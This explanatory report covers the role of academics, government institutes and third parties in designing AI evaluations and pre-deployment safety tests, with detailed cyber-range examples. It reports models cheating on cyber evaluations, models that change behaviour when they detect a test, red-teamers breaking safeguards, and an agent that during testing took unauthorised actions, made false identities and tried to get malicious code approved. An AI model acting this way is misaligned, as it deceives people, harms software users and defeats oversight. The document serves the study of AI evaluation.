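# The role of academic researchers in AI evaluation standards and government safety testing

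## What AI evaluation standards are and who sets them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or could be made to do. An evaluation standard is an agreed rule for designing, running, scoring or reporting such a test. Governments care about both because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may help people break into computer networks or make weapons, and a developer's assurance about its own product is weak evidence. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test these models, often before their public release. Developers, private testing organisations and university scientists also write and run tests. People disagree about how much of this work independent scientists, chiefly those at universities, should do.

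### The terms, through one test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, published the results of a cyberattack test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute built the network with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. Each model started on one machine with a network connection and no login details for the company's Windows systems. It had to take administrative control of the research division and prove it by obtaining the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password. The testers gave it only that objective and planted no route for it to find. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the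 older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A cyber benchmark might hold a few hundred short puzzles, each with a secret string of text hidden in a target computer, so that software can mark the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes heavy use of these "capture the flag" puzzles, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Zero Energy, by contrast, is an evaluation built around one long task. Writers use these terms differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tests, while other writers call a single test a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity.

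Red teaming is more open-ended because testers try to make a model behave harmfully or fail. A cyber specialist, for example, might spend days trying to get past the safeguards that should stop a model from writing attack code. UK AISI's red teamers either work through the steps of a scenario or start from a broad goal and see how far the model gets. This takes so many hours that they usually test each scenario only once, according to the AI Security Institute. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task with help from an AI model to people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. Zero Energy was not an uplift study, so it does not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

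Pre-deployment testing means running any of these tests before the developer releases the model. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of its model and that the released version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

### What to measure, how to score it, and what should follow

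UK AISI chose to measure whether a model can take over a well-defended network with no human help. Whether its simulated network, Zero Energy, tests that ability is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. The test looks like a strong measure of unaided attacking skill, but it is a weaker guide to the danger facing real companies because the simulated network had no human defenders, real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also pointed out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live business networks, so the test could either overstate or understate the danger.

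Running and scoring the test involves many smaller choices. UK AISI tested the models without their safeguards and turned off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation. Help Net Security reported that a misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. The choice of summary figure affects how cheap the attack appears. Help Net Security gave GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours and $168, whereas TRT Haber gave 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, presumably for a single fast run, so both reports can be accurate.

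Much of the published guidance deals with choices of this kind. One example is elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model performs near the level the test is meant to capture. With too little elicitation, the score understates what the model can do. But if testers adjust their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, they inflate the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to split the questions. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and leaving the rest untouched until the final run. It also tells evaluators to read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as a model looking up the answers online.

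The hardest decision is which test results should change a model's release. A developer might delay the model, add safeguards, restrict who can use it, or do nothing. UK AISI's early plan was to identify capability thresholds, meaning abilities that signal a severe risk and should trigger some action, and to define in advance which test results would count as crossing them. In the same account, though, UK AISI judged the science too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe. The International Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. In a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November 2026, UK AISI's leaders said that developers still set the acceptable level of risk for their own products and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to it, according to Inc. Russia. The institute plans to publish drafts of voluntary industry standards on risk management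 and monitoring within weeks.

### The forms a standard can take

A standard may cover any of these decisions, and it may bind people strictly or hardly at all. The most formal standards are documents that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization adopt after a set procedure of drafting and voting.

Government guidance is looser. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, issued a draft on running benchmark tests and took comments until the end of March. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary. NIST issued a draft on uplift studies on 24 November with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current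 term for AI.

Companies can also sign voluntary codes, such as the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter requires that test results reflect the model and not a flaw in the test (internal validity), hold outside test conditions (external validity), and be reproducible by others. In another example, the heads of AI companies signed commitments on internal evaluations and outside audits at the White House in September 2026, as described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

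Other standards are common practices that nobody has to adopt formally. UK AISI's testers write down their methods, and even draft the report, before they receive a model. This practice, called preregistration, comes from other sciences, and the International Network now lists it as best practice. Software can also spread practices. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running tests, and anyone who uses it adopts some of the institute's choices about how to query models and log results. Some standards, such as AEF-1 for third-party evaluations, cover the evaluator's working conditions rather than the test itself.

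### The organisations involved

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models, decide when to release them, and choose which outsiders may examine them beforehand. They can limit outside firms' access to the models or do without those firms' evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

The British government launched UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, when it made its Frontier AI Taskforce permanent (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025, when ministers said it would concentrate on security and crime and would not work on bias or freedom of speech (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). It is part of the science ministry. It has no legal power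 to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The American counterpart is part of NIST and has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". By 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about its work use the older abbreviation. Its tasks include writing guidelines, making voluntary agreements with developers,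 and leading unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. In 2026 it reached new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). NIST also runs a consortium through which companies, universities and non-profits contribute to its work on measurement.

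The European Commission created the EU AI Office in early 2024. Unlike the other two, it has legal backing from the EU's AI Act and oversees the act's rules on general-purpose models.

These bodies meet in an international network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK is its coordinator for 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The British institute, the American institute and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names within a year of one another. The members have also tested models together.

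Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both the developer and the government that test models or audit a developer's safety practices. A prominent example is METR, an American non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. University researchers are involved in nearly every part of this system.

### What academics do, and what they control

Academics may develop methods that others then use. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has co-written a paper on testing AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. Kapoor told the Associated Press that older methods checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so missed serious mistakes along the way. Other academics act as advisers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)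 presents its researchers' findings on the reliability of agents to NIST. Academics can also receive grants. In 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a research centre on AI testing.

Some academics work inside a testing body, either as employees or as secondees, who work there temporarily and keep their university post. Academics also serve as testers, for instance when a biologist or security specialist joins a red team, and as auditors, who check whether a developer's tests and safety practices are sound. Finally, anyone with an account can act as a critic by testing the public version of a model and publishing what they find, though only after the developer has decided to release it.

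A person's title is a poor guide to how much say they have. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish two kinds of control that people often confuse. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers, how to score it and how to read the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the models, computing power, data and money the test depends on. They also split design authority into two levels, content and framework. A researcher who writes tasks for a test has authority over its content, but someone else may have authority over its framework, which includes the definition of harm, the scoring tools and the analysis.

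Different organisations often hold the two kinds of authority, over a test's design and over the means to run it. African researchers designed AfroBench, a benchmark that covers 64 African languages, but they ran it on temporary computing credits from two providers and had no guarantee that they could repeat the work on newer models. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that tests speech recognition, controlled both the design of its tests and its grant-funded computers. Adan and colleagues treat such a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, because no provider can withdraw it at will. In one of the network's joint exercises, the EU AI Office ran tests that other institutes had designed.

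The same distinction applies to the academic roles. A critic working after release can design any test but usually has only black-box access, meaning they can send a model inputs and see its outputs but not its internal workings. An adviser may have neither kind of authority, because the agency can ignore the adviser's comments. An employee of a testing body works with models and computers that few universities could obtain, but the employer chooses the projects. Neither kind of authority includes the decision to release. In the Zero Energy test, UK AISI controlled the design, while OpenAI controlled the models and the decision to release them.

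People disagree about who should decide how to design the tests that governments rely on, and who should supply the infrastructure. Some want independent scientists, mainly at universities, to take a leading part. Others want governments to build up their own technical staff and have them do the testing. Still others would give the main role to specialised third-party evaluators. These three groups can overlap in practice, since a professor may spend two years at a government institute or leave a university to found a testing organisation.

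## The case for giving independent scientists a leading part

The weaker claim is that governments and developers should consult scientists before they settle on a test, and few people object to that. The stronger claim is that scientists who work for neither should have authority over the test's design. The usual arguments, if they succeed, support the stronger claim, but most of the scientists who make them ask for less.

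### Why developers should not grade their own tests

A developer that writes the safety test for its own product has an obvious reason to write an easy one. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, saw how companies handled this while on loan to the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) explained that companies had agreed to government testing because it let them say they were not "grading our own homework" and might protect them from liability after a disaster. He thought little of their in-house work, saying that "every company makes up a bunch of stuff and they call it red teaming".

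Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), mostly university researchers, wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at the request of the state's governor. They cite a precedent from the energy industry, where companies did not fully share with policymakers or the public what they knew about the climate effects of their products, and where outside assessment could have supplied the missing evidence. They add that even an honest developer cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology alone, and that thousands of outsiders are willing to look for problems.

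In 2026 there was active debate over who should write the tests. When the White House considered a working group of executives and officials to plan the vetting of new models, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a group designed jointly with the companies under review could not be independent. In September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate their own industry.

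Developers' conflict of interest is a good reason to keep them from controlling the tests, but not a reason to favour universities in particular, since a civil servant or a private testing firm can also be independent of the developer. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The signatories wanted evaluators whom no frontier AI company owns, whose pay does not depend on their findings and who keep full editorial control. A private organisation could meet all these conditions.

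### Results that other people can check

A better reason to choose scientists is that they customarily publish their methods so that others can repeat them and find mistakes. AI testing needs this because its methods are unsettled. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluations, said that researchers have not worked out how to test even the simplest form of AI effectively. Each step from a single model to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

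Developers often publish too little for anyone to repeat their safety tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, researchers disclose more when a claim matters more, but claims about the safety of frontier models often come with less disclosure. A paper on image recognition usually includes code and a fixed test set, while a statement that outside testers found no dangerous help with biological weapons almost never includes the test protocol or the reasoning behind the danger threshold.

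Vishwarupe and colleagues use the example of Anthropic, which disclosed a good deal about Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for the model, and UK AISI published its own evaluation. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders still could not reproduce the findings that mattered for safety.

The four Oxford computer scientists want NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to make authors list every safety claim in a paper and place each in one of three tiers. They illustrate this with an invented paper about training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons:

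- The authors say that training moved the refusal rate on a public test set from 71 to 94 per cent. This claim goes in the public tier, so they release everything that others need to rerun the test.
- They also say that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 sensitive prompts. This goes in the controlled tier. A panel of five to seven university researchers and staff from government institutes inspects the material in confidence and publishes a statement on whether the evidence is adequate.
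- Finally, they say that 90 days of monitoring showed no rise in incidents. This goes in the restricted tier, for evidence that authors cannot share even in confidence. They may mention it as background but may not use it to argue that the model is fit for release.

Under this scheme, outside scientists could reject a developer's safety claim, but only in a paper the developer had chosen to submit. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect companies to submit anyway, because peer review brings prestige and regulators give it weight. That is plausible for a paper about a new method, but less so for a decision to release a model, which a company can justify on its own website. The scheme would also start small, with the confidential panel taking at most five papers per conference cycle in its pilot. And a test can give the same result every time while measuring the wrong thing, although publishing the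 materials gives other people a chance to notice.

### Knowledge of the harms

Computer scientists alone cannot judge many of the harms that tests are meant to predict. A biologist is more likely to know which step in making a pathogen defeats most amateurs, and so which questions a bioweapons test should include. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues argue that testers from many disciplines, institutions and backgrounds will find what developers miss. They also observe that citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms. These points make a stronger case for a broad group of testers than for one made up only of scientists.

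Some evidence suggests that universities give officials material that companies do not. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After adjusting for comment length, they found that businesses cited less evidence overall, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The count does not show that the universities' evidence was better. About half of the cited research was preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and every type of commenter cited its own work.

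### How much authority each proposal would give

A 2024 commentary in Fortune made the plainest case for having independent scientists lead. The writer wanted a meeting of no more than two dozen scientists from the main AI countries, modeled on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The group would write a framework for safe AI, which companies would adopt voluntarily and governments would turn into law only where they had to.

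Reich also wants experts to write technical standards, but would draw them from the whole profession. Reich argues that a legislature can require watermarks in AI-generated content but has neither the knowledge nor the role to write the watermarking standard. Reich would leave that to people "deep in the profession", many of whom work for AI companies. Reich regards the profession as immature, and said that fewer than one in ten abstracts of recent NeurIPS papers contain the word "safety" or "security". As one remedy, Reich suggested to an audience of safety researchers that they stand for election to the boards of the big conferences.

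The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", but nobody has settled which protocols qualify. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants NeurIPS to help researchers agree on which evaluations are valid and reliable, what they cost to run, and where no good one exists. Politicians would still decide how much testing to demand. But if regulators adopted the scientists' list, companies would in effect have to run the tests on it, giving the scientists much of the authority over test design without any official post.

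If NeurIPS decided which tests count, not everyone involved would be an independent scientist. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies supply many of the conference's attendees, some of its leaders and much of its money, but thinks it can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Such rules would be harder to apply here, because a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, whereas a company has a stake in nearly every decision about tests.

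Several other prominent statements support only the weak claim, or something slightly stronger. The journal Nature's *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it* (2024) called for academic and industry scientists to oversee powerful AI "together". Nature's editors also wanted governments and research funders to collaborate, according to Academica's *Academia must be involved in development of AGI*. Shared oversight is more than consultation, but it leaves open who makes the final decision on a test. In the California report, policymakers would set the standards for what companies disclose, and many kinds of outsiders would check the companies' claims, with legal protection for good-faith research (a safe harbour).

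Bommasani was also the first author of *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in Science in 2025. According to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the paper's advice is that policymakers should create the conditions for scientists to reach agreement, including on what they do not know, though deep divisions among AI researchers will make this hard. Policymakers would remain in charge. Because Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, and Vishwarupe and colleagues describe their proposal as an extension of his NeurIPS paper, these four documents come from one school of thought and should not count as four separate endorsements.

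### Who writes the protocol in other fields

Supporters of independent testing often compare AI to medicine. In Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion writer asked readers to imagine a drug company that funds a trial, selects the investigators and decides which findings to publish. Drug companies do fund and run most trials of their own new products, and they usually write the protocols too. As Hatheway notes, they work within a framework that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lays down. Their results are credible because the FDA can halt a trial, examine the data and refuse to approve the drug. The comparison therefore supports a powerful regulator more than it supports tests that academics write. It also fits AI awkwardly, because a drug trial tests whether one product treats one condition, and a general-purpose model has no single use to test.

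Medical researchers have more influence than AI researchers over how evidence in their field is judged. Health bodies use a scoring system called GRADE to decide how far to trust a set of studies, and Bommasani points out that AI policy has no equally mature process. Developing an AI version of GRADE would be a more modest goal than writing the government's tests, and universities are well suited to it.

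Crash tests give scientists no special authority either. In the United States, a federal regulator writes the procedures for compulsory crash tests, and carmakers certify their own cars against them. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues discuss the related history of seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the federal government required belts in all new cars in 1968, after years of fact-finding and industry opposition. They concede that AI changes too quickly for such a long debate. AI is also harder to test because some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, as Vishwarupe and colleagues note, whereas a car should behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

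Climate science comes closer to putting scientists in charge. Governments and organisations nominate experts to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and a bureau of experts selects the authors, who write the assessment. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but according to Bommasani, the scientists can veto any change that departs from the scientific consensus. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), by Oxford researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a weaker role for scientists in AI. Experts would draft the UN panel's annual report, but a separate advisory council, meant to provide political legitimacy, could amend the wording by a two-thirds vote.

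The IPCC is a useful precedent for judging AI tests but a poor one for designing them, because its authors assess existing research and do not write protocols for new measurements or set limits on emissions. Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, whereas anyone who tests an unreleased model needs its developer's cooperation.

Reich's favourite comparison is gene editing, where scientists did make a rule for themselves. As Reich tells it, Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, grew alarmed about its uses soon after the discovery and called together the other leading researchers, who published an appeal for a voluntary halt to its use on human embryos. A Chinese researcher later edited the genes of twins, and journals and conferences shut him out. Reich asked whether anyone could name an AI developer who had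 broken a norm but no law and suffered professionally for it. The question is a good one, but the scientists' rule did not prevent the experiment. Exclusion worked as a punishment because academic biologists need journals and conferences, which AI companies can do without.

### Politics, narrow panels and slow agreement

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes a case for scientist-led talks, because scientists are used to admitting uncertainty and can meet even when their governments are rivals. In March 2024, for example, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing to discuss "red lines" for AI. The paper also warns that some scientists bring their own political bias to the work, and that politicians can co-opt "independent" experts, reinterpret their findings or blame them for unpopular decisions. Experts can be drawn into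 political fights even when they are right. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, gives the example of vaccines, which are safe but still politically contested. Tran and colleagues cite research which found that only 5 per cent of the scientific papers cited by American congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both political sides.

Reich replies that partial protection is worth having. The US Federal Reserve has ties to politics but still acts as an expert body, and Reich thinks a testing institute could do the same. Bommasani would keep scientists to questions that depend on expertise, such as which evaluations to trust, and away from questions such as whether to regulate AI at all. This helps with scoring and validity, but not much with choosing what to test. British ministers, for instance, could not have settled by experiment whether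 they were right to keep UK AISI away from bias and freedom of speech. Scientists therefore have a much stronger claim to authority over how to measure a harm than over which harms should be measured.

A related complaint is that expert panels are small and unrepresentative. Nature's *Panels of peers are needed to gauge AI's trustworthiness*, a response to a proposal that experts interview AI models to gauge their understanding, warned of "anointing a select group of elites" as judges. That description would fit both Fortune's two dozen scientists and the confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues want. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that few people are qualified to serve and that some have ties to the companies, so they would bar anyone from reviewing a recent collaborator's work for five years. Such rules make the panel more independent, but they also shrink the already small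 pool of people who can serve on it.

One answer is to let members of the public help decide which harms matter and leave the measurement to scientists. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity that works on poverty, has described a trial of public deliberation held alongside the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Over four days, panel members questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. They then presented recommendations to people from industry, government, universities and civil society. The trial suggests that ordinary people can form considered views on AI quickly. Panel members did not help design a test, so it is still unclear whether their views could be accurately turned into tasks and scoring rules.

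The most practical objection is that agreement takes too long. Bommasani counts six IPCC assessments in 37 years, and the Zero Energy results suggest that AI models improve much faster than that. Bommasani responds that researchers who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to reduce the uncertainty. For example, experts who are divided over the danger of openly released models broadly agree that they should measure how much risk these models add compared with existing technology. Bommasani also proposes cheap trials, including debates at NeurIPS and surveys before and after the conference, to find out where experts already agree.

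This reply works better for methods than for the tests themselves. A rule about holding back some questions for the final run can last through many generations of models, while a set of hacking tasks may become too easy within months. A slow scientific body could reasonably write such a rule, but someone faster would have to keep the tasks up to date.

Consensus can also distort what scientists report. Bommasani acknowledges critics' claim that IPCC authors have favoured the expected outcomes on which they can agree and played down extreme ones. This tendency would be a serious fault in AI testing, because governments test frontier models largely for rare and severe harms, the risks on which AI experts disagree most. The IPCC partly addresses the problem by attaching standard likelihood terms to uncertain findings and recording dissent from authors and reviewers.

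## The case for testing by governments' own technical staff

A government that employs its own testers can rewrite a test as soon as models become too capable for it, without waiting for a scientific body to agree. Supporters of this approach want officials to control test design, including what to test and how to interpret the results. They expect academics to contribute as employees, on secondment from their universities or as advisers. The United Kingdom and the United States have both built such teams, which fared very differently in 2026.

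### Reasons for keeping the work inside government

The most practical reason for governments to use their own technical staff is that they can test models the public cannot use. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Early access also lets developers fix problems before release. According to an article from CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. These would have let users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before the release. A university team might have found the same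 weaknesses on launch day, but by then any other user might have found them too.

Some tests also require classified information. As CEPA points out, government institutes can draw on national security information that developers do not have. A tester with security clearance can compare a model's advice on a weapon with classified information about it, and can report a dangerous result to people cleared to read it. Most academics cannot do either, and their careers depend on publishing.

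Governments can also keep test questions secret. A developer that knows what a test contains can train its model on the answers, perhaps by accident when it gathers text from the web, and the score then partly measures memory. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Hickok (2026), a severe critic of classified testing, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that secrecy in cyber tests prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

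But a university or a private firm can also keep its questions secret, so this argument favours governments only where the questions themselves contain state secrets. Secret questions do not stop a model from cheating during the test, either. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 study that found cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions.

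Speed is a better argument for a permanent staff. A team that already has its test environments, computers and security arrangements can start testing when it receives a model, whereas a panel of professors has to fit the work around teaching and other research. UK AISI published its Mythos results six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The last argument is about democracy. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies could not be left to "mark their own homework" and that this was a job for democratic institutions. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It wanted the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by universities among others, to decide which risks society should accept. Democratic accountability is a good reason for ministers to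 set the limit on acceptable danger, but a weaker reason for civil servants to write the hacking tasks, since voters have no particular view on how to score them.

### How UK AISI works

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, which few university departments could match. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the advisory board. Other academics receive some of its research grants. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, The New York Times reported.

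Access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The British government has signed memorandums with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and the AI Security Institute began a further research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 that covers shared data and joint publications. Microsoft followed in May 2026. It is unclear how much the companies disclose beyond the models themselves. The AI Security Institute describes "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the companies discuss their safety methods but not how they train the models.

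UK AISI publishes a lot, including results for named models, free testing software and studies of its own methods, but it also withholds a lot. The New York Times found that it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. When its red team breaks a model's safeguards, as it did in about six hours with a new version of ChatGPT, it tells the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This probably makes the models safer, but readers of a published evaluation cannot tell what the institute left out or whether the developer fixed everything.

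The institute has disclosed at least one serious failure of its own. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 it ran 122 cyber tests in which AI agents had internet access and the developers' cyber filters were off, to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of those tests, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no real-world harm. The incident weakens the assumption that a government laboratory is a safe place to test dangerous models, although an agency that worked in secret might never have disclosed it.

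### The Mythos test

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on the model. One was the institute's set of capture-the-flag puzzles. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

Each puzzle tests one skill, while a real attack joins dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Testers gave Mythos ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos finished the attack three times, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average.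 The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still improving as it approached the token limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might have got further.

Mythos failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. UK AISI declined to conclude that the model is bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before them. The institute also qualified the model's success on The Last Ones. That network had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. It promised harder networks, and one result was Zero Energy, the test it published in December.

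UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos is the best single piece of evidence for government testing. The testers did not work for the developer, almost nobody else could examine the model, and the results appeared while policymakers were still deciding how to respond. The results came out six days after Anthropic's announcement, but UK AISI may have had the model for some time before that. The institute could also work quickly because it had been building cyber tests since 2023 and had already tried seven other models on its simulated networks. A well-funded university laboratory could have built the same networks, but it is less likely that Anthropic would have given it the model.

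### What voluntary access is worth

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, published the main criticism of this arrangement. The group praised UK AISI's technical ability but objected that AISI relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to a regulator that could act on its findings, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group wanted a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when a model causes harm.

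Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had told Parliament a few days earlier that UK AISI already received recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. eWEEK reported that he defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation. His reply was reasonable at the time, since a new law might have given the institute little it did not already have.

The case for testing by governments' own staff looked much weaker by the end of September. That month, UK AISI disclosed that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration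 reversed its position after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the access would last, Narayan conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome was, The Indian Express reported.

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee largely sided with the critics. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of power to obtain models, independently verify companies' safety claims or halt a release. It also noted that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not have made the White House withdraw its request,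 and a company caught between the two governments might have delayed its British launch. The law would help most against a developer that refused to cooperate, which was not the problem in September.

None of this puts universities ahead. They too depend on the developers' goodwill, and they have no diplomats to negotiate for them.

### CAISI's agreements and the halt to its reports

The American testing body, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). But it is in the country where most leading developers are based. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to the relationships it had formed with OpenAI and Anthropic under President Biden. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers supplied models with reduced safeguards,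 which let testers measure capabilities that the usual safeguards would hide, and CAISI could test in classified settings.

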